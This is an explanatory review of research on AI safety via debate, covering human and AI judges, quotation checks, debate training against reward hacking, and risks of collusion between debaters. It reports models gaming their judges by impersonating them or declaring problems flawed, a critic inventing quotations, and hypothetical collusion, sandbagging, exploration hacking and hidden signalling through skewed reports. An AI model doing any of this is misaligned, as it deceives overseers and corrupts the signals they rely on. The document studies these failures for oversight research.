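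The comparison suggests that developers could use such rules in AI debate either by training debaters not to make certain kinds of argument or by having a mediator remove those arguments before the judge sees them. Both methods would aim to prevent judge hacking, in which a debater wins through features of a message unrelated to whether it is correct. A lawyer does much the same by describing a defendant's unpleasant character to win a contract case.

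Rules designed for trials may not carry over to the questions people would want AI systems to debate. Some may also serve purposes other than accuracy, such as fairness to defendants, so their long history doesn't prove that they help juries find the truth. Letting a mediator exclude misleading arguments also creates a risk, because the mediator could remove good ones too. The judge would then be relying on filtered evidence, and neither debater could restore what was removed.

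## AI debate when the judge sees only what the debaters reveal

A courtroom judge can usually ask to see a whole document, but a person overseeing an AI system may not have time to read everything the system has read, or may not understand it. For such cases, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that AI systems be trained to argue against each other. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The reward is zero-sum, so one system's gain equals the other's loss.

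In an example from Irving and colleagues, two AI systems debate where the judge should go on holiday, one arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The systems follow one line of objections until they reach a point the judge can settle, without listing everything relevant to the choice. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues supported with an argument from complexity theory and a small experiment.

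Some questions depend on more material than any judge could look at, such as an image with ten billion pixels. The debating systems then reveal small pieces of it, and the judge sees only what they select. Those pieces have to be genuine, because this kind of debate needs hard evidence. Irving and colleagues write that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin.

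### Revealing an image one pixel at a time

The experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues first trained a small AI model, the judge, to recognise a digit from four or six of its bright pixels, chosen at random. Two agents then saw the whole picture. One named the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing bright pixels. The judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better. It was naive because it treated the pixels the agents had chosen as a random sample.

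| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest agent wins, lie fixed in advance | Honest agent wins, lie can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48% | 85% | 60% |
| 6 | 59% | 89% | 74% |

When the liar had to name a digit in advance, the honest agent got credit for an image only if it could beat all nine possible lies. Without that requirement, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so it could fit its lie to the pixels already revealed. With four pixels, requiring the liar to name a digit in advance raised the honest agent's win rate by 25 points.

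Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because the rules let agents reveal only bright pixels. An honest agent therefore couldn't refute a claim that a 5 was an 8 by revealing a black pixel where the 8 would have a stroke.

Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, who debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The debaters can say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel. If one debater claims that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, the other can reveal a pixel there to disprove it. A debater who doesn't has in effect conceded the point, so the judge can draw a conclusion from the silence, as a sceptical judge does. In informal games, the liar usually lost.

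### Hiding a story from the judge

Testing debate in ordinary language requires debaters who know more than the judge and questions with known answers. Most researchers have used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mainly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. People who skim a story often answer wrongly, but careful readers agree on the answer. In the hidden-passage design, two debaters read the story and argue for different answers, one right and one wrong. The judge sees only their arguments and the lines they choose to quote.

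Debaters have to quote the story exactly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let each debater write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 from the story, and used software that highlighted the quoted words. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a tool that marked quotations as verified if they exactly matched text in the story and unverified otherwise. They told judges to trust only verified quotations.

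Checking quotations against the original text stops debaters from inventing lines, so the judge can trust that a quoted line is real. Khan and colleagues think their results depend on this check. Without it, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer was right, and a judge who hadn't read the original couldn't tell.

The check doesn't stop a debater from quoting out of context. Suppose the story reads "The captain had betrayed them, or so the crew believed." A debater can quote the first five words, and the software will confirm them. The judge then depends on the other debater to supply the rest of the sentence.

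A debater can also draw a false conclusion from a complete and accurate quotation. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) gives an example from a story in which an alien ship is taking its passengers to its masters. One writer, who had to argue that the masters were bounty hunters, quoted a real line in which the ship worries about its passengers arriving damaged, and said that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The rebuttal quoted another line, in which the ship says its masters only want to question and examine the passengers, and added that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that something is absent from a story, but a judge can notice that the other side hasn't quoted any mention of it.

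The check also doesn't prevent judge hacking. An earlier experiment, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), found that ten extra words made people about one percentage point more likely to choose an answer, and each extra quotation added about four points. Khan and colleagues found that the order and length of the arguments swayed AI judges, so they ran each debate in both orders and limited its length.

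### Early failures and successes

The single-turn experiment was an early test of debate on these questions and found no benefit. Parrish and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right or wrong answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger if that answer was wrong. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to answer each question and, unlike judges in the hidden-passage design, could look through the story during that time.

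About half of the questions used a wrong answer that hurried readers had often picked and careful readers had rated the most tempting of the wrong options. Judges got 68% of these questions right with the story alone, 73% when they also had both sides' quotations, and 72% when they had the quotations and the arguments. So quotations picked by people with opposed interests helped the judges, but adding arguments built on those quotations didn't help further. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

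Because the writers hadn't seen each other's arguments, the two-turn experiment added rebuttals. This time, 16 judges who had done well in a trial run had up to five minutes for each judgment. Those who saw only the story and quotations were right 75% of the time. Those who also read the arguments were right 73% of the time before seeing the rebuttals and 72% afterwards. When Parrish and colleagues gave judges a stronger reason to abstain when unsure, the arguments and rebuttals still made no significant difference.

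Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. They hid the whole story from the judges, let them question the debaters, and let each judge decide when to end the debate. A debater could never be sure of having the last word, so the opponent might get to answer any lie. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team.

The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The consultant was equally likely to defend the right or the wrong answer, and could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. In the debates, they saw only what the debaters revealed, which was 3.5% of the story on average.

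Michael and colleagues reviewed the judges' mistakes and found that in 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In debate, the honest debater could supply that evidence, but in 46% of the debate errors the honest debater had left out something important. In a quarter of the debate errors, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other.

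The scoring rule shows how costly the confident mistakes were. A judge ended each session by stating a probability for each answer, and scored

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge asked for another round)

A judge who stopped immediately and gave each answer a 50% probability would score −1. One who gave the right answer only 5% would score −4.3 or worse. Judges averaged −0.89 after debates between people and −1.24 after consultancies with people. By this measure, judges did worse after talking to a lone consultant than if they had stopped immediately at 50%, even though they chose the right answer three times out of four.

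Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human advocates. Judges were right 78% of the time after AI debates and 80% after AI consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new material as people did. It was also worse at misleading judges. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time with human consultants and 87% with GPT-4. They were right less often when GPT-4 argued for the correct answer.

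Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters a few months later. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive one. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds and had the same total length.

| | Judges | No advocate | One advocate | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates | People | – | 74% | 84% |
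| Michael and colleagues, AI advocates | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI advocates | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI advocates | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advocates were. Choosing from more drafts made debaters better at arguing for both answers, but it helped more when they were arguing for the right one, so judges became more accurate. With a lone consultant, it helped more when the consultant was arguing for the wrong answer, so judges became less accurate. The debaters' skill still limited the judges' accuracy. When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had made a weak case, usually by picking poor quotations.

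### Whether the second side helps by replying or just by being there

In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge sees evidence selected for both answers and hears each side reply to its opponent. Double consultancy separates the effects of these two differences. The judge hears one consultant for each answer, but neither consultant sees or responds to what the other has said. If judges do better with double consultancy than with a single consultant, the second consultant's evidence is helping. If they do better still with debate, the replies are helping too.

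In the first section's coin example, the second reporter's selection was enough to correct the first's, and neither had to respond to the other. But quotations can mislead in ways that coin flips can't. If one debater cuts a sentence short, a consultant for the other side who doesn't know this has no particular reason to quote the missing half.

The single-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues was close to a double consultancy, since the writers worked independently. The two-turn experiment added one round of replies, which made no measurable difference. However, the judges could look at the story themselves, so they had less need for anyone to correct a misleading quotation. Michael and colleagues found that many judges went wrong by stopping after the opening statements, which suggests that replies matter more when the story is hidden. Comparing debate only with a single consultant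 can't show how much of debate's 10-point advantage came from the replies.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which more people have strong views than on an obscure science-fiction story. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Before any discussion, the two groups were about equally accurate, as mainstream views were little help with specific claims, such as one comparing homemade cloth masks with surgical ones.

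GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It had reference sources to cite, and judges could ask it questions. Judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% in the 448 debate sessions and went from 61% to 60% in the 448 consultancy sessions.

| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |

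Debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges by about the same amount. Its advantage over consultancy was much larger for mainstream judges because the consultant misled them more. Mainstream judges began with the right answer and abandoned it in 23% of their consultancy sessions, compared with 9% of their debates. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was small enough to be due to chance. The final version of the study added claims about climate change, and Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10% across the two topics.

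Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They balanced each group so that about half the participants started with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides from its background knowledge, with no hidden text, and each person judged a single debate or consultancy.

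Debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while accuracy with consultancy went from 51% to 49%. The debate group started below chance, so some of its gain may be regression to the mean. When Carro and colleagues tested whether people could apply what they had learned to a related question, accuracy was also 58%, which wasn't significantly better than chance. The accuracy of several people's combined votes, weighted by confidence, rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it.

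### How often the consultant is wrong

In nearly all of these comparisons, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this as a worst case for the usual way of training AI systems, which rewards answers that people approve of. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. But a model in everyday use presumably answers more than half of its users' questions correctly.

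Rahman and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. After consultancy, judges were right about 84% of the time if the consultant had argued for the truth, and 37% if it had argued for a falsehood. If the consultant is right with probability q, and judges respond to it in the same way, their accuracy is

0.84 × q + 0.37 × (1 − q)

When q is 0.5, this gives the 60% that Rahman and colleagues found. When q is about 0.7, it gives 70%, the same as debate, so a consultant that was right more often than that would beat debate. The same calculation for the human advocates in Michael and colleagues' experiment gives a threshold of about 86%.

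Consultancy therefore did poorly partly because the experimenters so often made the consultant argue for something false. It still isn't a safe choice, because a consultant that is right 90% of the time may be wrong on exactly the questions where it has something to hide, and the judge can't tell which those are. Even with a consultant that reliable, Rahman and colleagues' judges would still be wrong in most of the cases where the consultant was wrong.

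In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried a fairer comparison by letting the advocates choose which answer to defend. The AI judges were still less likely to accept a wrong answer after a debate than after a consultancy.

### AI models as judges

People can't judge every debate a company might use to train or monitor its systems, so weaker AI models would do much of the judging. Whether debate helps these models seems to depend on whether they lack information that the debaters have.

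Khan and colleagues' AI judges couldn't see the story and got 48% of the questions right without help, so they had a lot to gain from good quotations. Kenton and colleagues compared this kind of task with others, including mathematics, coding and logic, in which the judge sees the same material as the debaters but is a weaker model. Debate beat a consultant arguing for a randomly assigned answer on every task. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the text was hidden, but the results were mixed on the other tasks. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

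Carro and colleagues' AI judges probably knew many of the facts already from their training. The debates moved them in different directions.

| AI judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. A judge that is already right 85% of the time can lose more right answers than it can gain, and each debate includes a capable argument for the wrong answer. Gemma may have been too weak to spot the flaws in such arguments. Consultancy was no better for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 84% to 77%.

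In another part of the experiment, Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a particular belief about each topic. After debate, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with true beliefs and raising it from 11% to 21% with false ones. This may be because a debate always includes an argument for the judge's existing belief, while a consultant often argues only against it. But the researchers had told the model both to keep its assigned belief and to revise it for good reasons, so it may simply have been following the first instruction.

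Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. When the judges on a panel were all copies of one model and discussed the case, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one did. Panels that mixed models and personas didn't have this problem.

AI judges can do better than people. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas that matched their human participants, and it judged 78.5% of the COVID-19 claims correctly after debates. People judged 70.1% correctly, and GPT-4o without a persona got 69.8% right. But GPT-4o may have known more about COVID-19 to begin with, so its higher score doesn't necessarily mean it was better at weighing what the debaters told it.

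People also vary in how well they judge. The two best judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment got all 36 of their debates between people right. But a lack of skill alone doesn't explain the early failures, because Parrish and colleagues picked their 16 judges for their performance, and those judges still gained nothing from the arguments while they could consult the story themselves.

### Judges trained to expect selection

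The judge in the 2018 pixel test was trained on random pixels, so it did not account for anyone choosing which pixels it saw. In 2026, researchers revisited the test to see whether a judge trained on selected evidence would still need two advocates. They divided each image into 36 squares and showed the judge four. In consultancy, one agent named what the image showed and chose all four squares. In debate, a second agent chose some of the four to undermine the first agent's claim.

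The researchers began with a judge trained on random squares, as in 2018, and varied how strongly the agents optimized for winning. They used quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from its best options instead of always taking the best one. Widening the range of options makes the agent weaker, until it chooses squares completely at random.

As a lone consultant became stronger, it named the right class less often, because it found unusual combinations of squares that made the judge confident of a wrong answer. Its accuracy fell by 3 to 23 points across six sets of images. Debate's accuracy stayed roughly level, and with both agents at full strength, debate beat consultancy by 5 to 23 points. But debate never beat an agent that showed random squares and named the class the judge would find most likely on average by more than 3 points. The opponent mainly protected the judge from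 misleading selections and added little useful evidence of its own.

The researchers then trained a separate judge for each procedure, using the squares that agents actually chose under that procedure. These judges also saw the agent's claim. With handwritten digits, the consultant now named the right digit 94.4% of the time. When each of two debaters chose a pair of squares, the figure was between 93.4% and 94.1%, depending on the scoring rule. It fell to about 88% or 89% when they took turns choosing one square at a time. The trained judges had learned to accept the agent's claim most of the time but to give it less weight when the squares suggested it was false, which was enough to keep a lone consultant mostly honest.

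The trained judges resemble the sceptical judge in the disclosure models, who sometimes needs only one advocate. But the researchers could train these judges only because they knew the right answer for every image. Someone overseeing an AI system on questions that nobody can check lacks such training, as does a person judging a first debate.

Pictures also favour a lone advocate, because random squares from a picture of a digit usually suggest the right answer, while random lines from a long story would seldom help with a question about its plot. The judges in these experiments were small networks that saw no arguments, so a judge that can follow reasoning might benefit more from a second advocate.

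The image experiments also showed that debate can fail even when the debaters don't collude. Under one rule, the second agent named its own digit at the start and won by making that digit look more likely than the first agent's. If the first agent named the right digit, the second could do no better than name the same one. The score was then zero whichever squares they revealed, so neither had a reason to reveal useful ones. Under this rule, judges who couldn't see the agents' claims were right only 58% of the time, about the same as with random squares.

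The hidden-passage experiments prevent the debaters from agreeing by assigning them different answers, but Irving and colleagues' proposal lets them agree. The 2026 researchers solved this by letting the second agent name its digit only after all four squares had been revealed. The second agent then had a reason to look for squares that favoured another digit, and the first had a reason to show squares that supported its claim. With each agent choosing two squares, the judge's accuracy rose from 58% to 88%.

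## Training AI models by making them win debates

The debaters in the hidden-passage experiments were already trained, and losing a debate didn't change them. Irving and colleagues had proposed using debate for training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. If the score is a judge's verdict, the model learns to do whatever persuades the judge, which might be giving a correct answer with clear reasons or sounding confident.

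Judge hacking is one form of reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting mistakes in the scoring. To see why training encourages it, let q be the share of a model's answers that are right, a the chance that the judge accepts a right answer, and b the chance that the judge accepts a wrong one. The model's average reward is

q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose a model gets a share q = 0.7 of its answers right, and its average reward is a = 0.9 for a right answer and b = 0.3 for a wrong one. Its overall average reward is then 0.72. If the model learns enough to raise q to 0.75, it gains 0.03. If it instead learns a turn of phrase that raises b to 0.5, it gains 0.06, probably with less effort. After that, the same improvement in accuracy would add only 0.02, because raising b shrinks a − b, the extra reward for being right.

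### Alice, Bob and a weaker judge

Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent could prevent this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and solved about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge, as a new model might overtake the older one that a company uses to supervise it.

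The same model plays two roles. As Alice, it reasons privately and writes a solution with a final answer. As Bob, it reads the problem and Alice's solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique. The judge reads the problem, solution and critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The researchers run the judge eight times on each debate. Alice's reward is the share of votes for Alice, and Bob gets the rest, so a 6–2 vote gives Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. About half of the training attempts train the model as Alice and the rest as Bob.

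During debate training, the researchers used an answer key only to measure accuracy. For comparison, they trained one Alice on the judge's verdicts without a Bob, and another directly on the answer key to estimate how well the model could do with perfect scoring.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that after training, a company would use the model as Alice, keep only her first answer, and discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to a highly motivated defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. Bob is even allowed to lie, as long as Alice's answers improve.

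### What the lone model learned

The lone Alice learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising, while its accuracy on new problems rose, peaked and then fell. Alice inserted comments posing as the judge or Bob, used authoritative language, and declared problems flawed. It impersonated them about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

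With Bob in the debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy peaked slightly higher and levelled off instead of falling.

| What determined Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critique | 72.6% |
| The judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The answer key | 77.3% |

When Alice trained without Bob, using the judge instead of the answer key lowered performance by 4.7 percentage points. Debate recovered 2.1 of those points, or about 45%. These figures come from three training runs without Bob, four with Bob and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain the difference is, because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

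The levelling off matters more than the two extra points because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training the lone Alice in time. However, debate takes longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of the attempts train Alice.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton also worry about what else a model learns when it is rewarded for hacking. A coding model might discover that it can pass a test by rewriting the test. If training keeps rewarding this, the model may start to act more generally as if the ends justify the means. They see preventing such lessons as debate's main contribution to alignment, though the mathematics experiment didn't measure whether debate prevents them.

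Tricks seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. The model trained on the answer key scored much lower on new problems than on those it had practised, while the gap was smaller for the models trained on verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that exploiting a weakness in the judge may work on any problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A model could then learn a trick from a few problems and use it everywhere.

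In his more convincing critiques, Bob pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify, much as the builder in the roof dispute produced the pages that the homeowner left out. Bob also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers, but these objections seldom won a majority of the votes.

Competition without criticism didn't help. When the researchers showed the judge two separate solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, the model hacked the judge even faster than Alice did alone. In preliminary tests, a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic, so the researchers think training both roles is essential. But they also cite a project that imitated training by selecting the best of several drafts, where improving the critic added little.

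### Why Bob needed a word limit

Bob also hacked the judge. In preliminary experiments with no limit on length, Bob's critiques grew much longer, he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The reward formula helps explain why. If Bob can persuade the judge to reject nearly everything, a and b are both close to zero, so Alice gains almost nothing by being right. Bob's tricks narrow the gap between a and b by lowering a, whereas Alice's narrow it by raising b.

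The researchers therefore limited Bob's visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a larger penalty the further it went over. Bob could still reason privately at any length. Alice's accuracy then held up under all three limits, although Bob still used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that Alice's solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". At 150 words, Bob was more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate.

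Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute Bob's advantage to going second. He can tailor an attack to Alice's solution, while she has to write one that will survive any attack. They want a better remedy than a word limit, which may also keep Bob from explaining a subtle error. If the judge then misses the error, training will reward it. But judge hacking by the critic doesn't always make the answers less accurate. Kenton and colleagues describe a project on easier problems in which accuracy rose even as the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

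Asking Bob to be honest made little difference. When the instructions called Bob an "honest broker" and told Bob to confirm correct solutions, Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because the reward favoured attack. Incentives also overrode instructions telling Alice to give wrong answers, and accuracy recovered during training to about the same peak as before.

Bob had more to gain from bluffing when the judge was weaker. The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob then often invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. This is tampering, and the quotation checks from the story experiments would probably catch much of it. Letting Alice reply made the weak judge's verdicts more reliable and brought Alice's accuracy close to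 its level with the normal judge. This happened even though her replies were also full of capital letters and accusations. With the normal judge, letting her reply had made no difference.

Bob learned to recognise mistakes well when the researchers used the answer key to reward Bob for labelling solutions as right or wrong. Bob improved much more slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too erratic to learn from or too reluctant to change its mind, and in either case training an advocate can't make up for everything the judge fails to understand.

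### What training adds when the evidence is hidden

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that trained debaters on the hidden stories. It used a small open model, Llama 3 8B, and assigned each debater an answer to defend. The model wrote two versions of each speech, and the debate continued from both. Training then favoured the version that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side, without reference to the correct answer.

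Before training, the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants defended the right answer only half the time. The researchers corrected this by training the judge on verdicts people gave in earlier debates.

With training, the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained without an opponent convinced the judge 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

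The debaters had learned to use more evidence, quoting almost twice as many words as before. The consultants appeared to quote less than before, and 98% of the quotations in their second speeches were already in their first. To test whether the speeches would persuade a different judge, Arnesen and colleagues showed them to GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge. The debaters' win rates with the training judge and with GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of the judge used in training.

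This experiment also tested how much the debaters' replies contributed.

| What the judge considers | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, assessed separately and averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Debates with no replies were just as accurate, so most of debate's 9-point advantage came from the judge seeing a case for each answer. The small model may have been bad at refutation, so a more capable debater's replies might help more. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an opponent also helps during training, because a baseless claim looks weaker beside a well-supported one and so earns less reward.

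### When a critic makes the reward more accurate

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, studies programming problems and logic puzzles in which the judge sees everything the debaters see. A strong model proposes a solution, and a critic can agree or disagree with it. The judge then labels the solution right or wrong.

Across five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, the critic improved the labels in three and had no significant effect in two. The gains over consultancy were 7 to 16 points on a score that weights identifying right and wrong solutions equally. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the reward formula, b fell while a barely changed, so a model trained on these labels would gain more reward by being right instead of wrong.

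In the other two pairings, the critic was no more accurate than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking. When one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, reached the correct verdict without a critic, it had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of the cases reviewed. With a critic, it had done so in 16% to 31%. The judge tended to summarise the critic's view as if it were a witness's testimony.

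On the programming problems, a second independent consultant was less useful than a critic. In the story experiment, though, a second consultant gave the judge most of the benefit of debate, probably because the story was hidden and the consultant supplied evidence the judge couldn't otherwise see. A judge that can already see everything needs help finding mistakes, which another confident presentation doesn't provide. After one critique, further argument between the two sides changed few verdicts.

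The June 2026 update *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) adds a mathematics setting and concludes that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability. DeepMind's weakened judge shows that a judge can be poor at solving problems and still benefit from another round. But Elasky and colleagues measured the accuracy of the labels without training a model on them, so their results don't show how long that accuracy would last once a model was learning to exploit the judge.

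### Why opposed debaters might still collude

Debate fails if Bob sees a mistake and chooses not to mention it. Under a zero-sum reward, Bob has no motive to do this within a single debate, because his silence helps only Alice. The two can't gain by colluding, as the oil company's two geologists could by raising their combined pay, because Alice and Bob's combined reward is fixed.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that without zero-sum rewards, debaters have reasons to cooperate at the expense of accuracy. Even a rule meant to discourage confusing debates can create such a reason. Suppose the rule gives neither debater a reward when the judge can't decide. One debater, Bob, has a 40% chance of winning and notices a flaw that is hard to explain. If he mentions it, each side will have a 35% chance of winning, and there will be a 30% chance that the judge can't decide.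 If undecided debates split the reward equally, mentioning the flaw raises Bob's expected reward from 0.4 to 0.5. Under the rule above, it lowers his expected reward to 0.35, so he has a reason not to mention the flaw.

The debaters might also get around the rules altogether. The 2019 paper gives the examples of exploiting a bug in the debate software, or bribing or threatening the judge. If a bug let both debaters collect the full reward, they could gain by exploiting it together, and the game would no longer be zero-sum.

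#### Copies of the same model

Alice and Bob are usually the same model, which could make it easier for them to cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in the prisoner's dilemma, telling each model how similar its opponent was to itself. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and not at all at 100%.

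The models' reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs. A model that expects its opponent to make the same choice can conclude that cooperating will earn it a higher payoff. This reasoning doesn't apply directly to debate, because a zero-sum game has no outcome that both players prefer. But a model that regarded Alice and Bob as one agent would get a total reward of 1 whoever won. It would have no reason to compete, so even a slight preference about something outside the debate could determine its behavior. The DeepMind training discourages this by basing the update for each turn on the reward of the role that took it, not on the total. Kundu and colleagues didn't test debates, so whether similarity makes debaters collude is still unknown.

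#### Aims that outlast the debate

Two debaters who want opposite verdicts can still want the same outcome after the debate. For example, if Alice and Bob are copies of the same model, Alice might submit a program with a hidden security flaw that both want the company to install. If getting it installed matters more to Bob than winning, Bob could lose the debate on purpose. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that their debate experiments assume both sides really compete, whereas advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge.

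A debater might also pursue another aim without losing the debate or even saying anything false. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many different arguments can win the same debate, so the debater can choose those that serve another purpose. They analyse a debate in which one side reports a long series of probabilities and the other can successfully challenge only errors above a certain size. The first side can skew every probability slightly in one direction to convey information about an unrelated question. Each report reveals very little, but the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

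This resembles filtered evidence because the debater chooses what else the judge learns, even though each report is accurate enough to pass and the verdict is correct. Holland and colleagues suggest checking whether the reports keep leaning the same way over several rounds, which limits the debater's influence but doesn't eliminate it. Their results are mathematical and don't show that existing models behave this way.

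#### Training before collusion starts

Brown-Cohen and Kenton agree that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that models which are already misaligned could easily collude. They therefore argue for starting debate training before models are misaligned enough to collude. From then on, training should make collusion hard to learn. If the model writes several critiques of a flawed solution and one exposes the flaw, that critique gets a higher reward than the others, so training makes the model more likely to expose flaws in future.

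But this works only if Bob sometimes writes such a critique. A model could deliberately avoid trying the alternative in order to protect its behaviour, a strategy researchers call exploration hacking. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out an argument a developer could use to show that a debate-trained system is safe. The argument depends on preventing exploration hacking, but they say very little is known about how serious the problem is or how to prevent it. When Brown, Kirch and colleagues instructed debaters to underperform and collude on certain topics, the debaters improved more slowly on those topics, but the researchers ruled out collusion as the cause.

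DeepMind's tests with bad instructions give some support to the idea that training can restore competition. Using the weakened judge, the researchers told Alice to answer wrongly and Bob to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. Alice's accuracy still rose to about the same peak as in ordinary debates, but Bob kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts were worse. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test because the misbehaviour came from a prompt rather than from training. None of these experiments compares models that started debate training before becoming misaligned with models that started it afterwards, so the argument about timing is untested.

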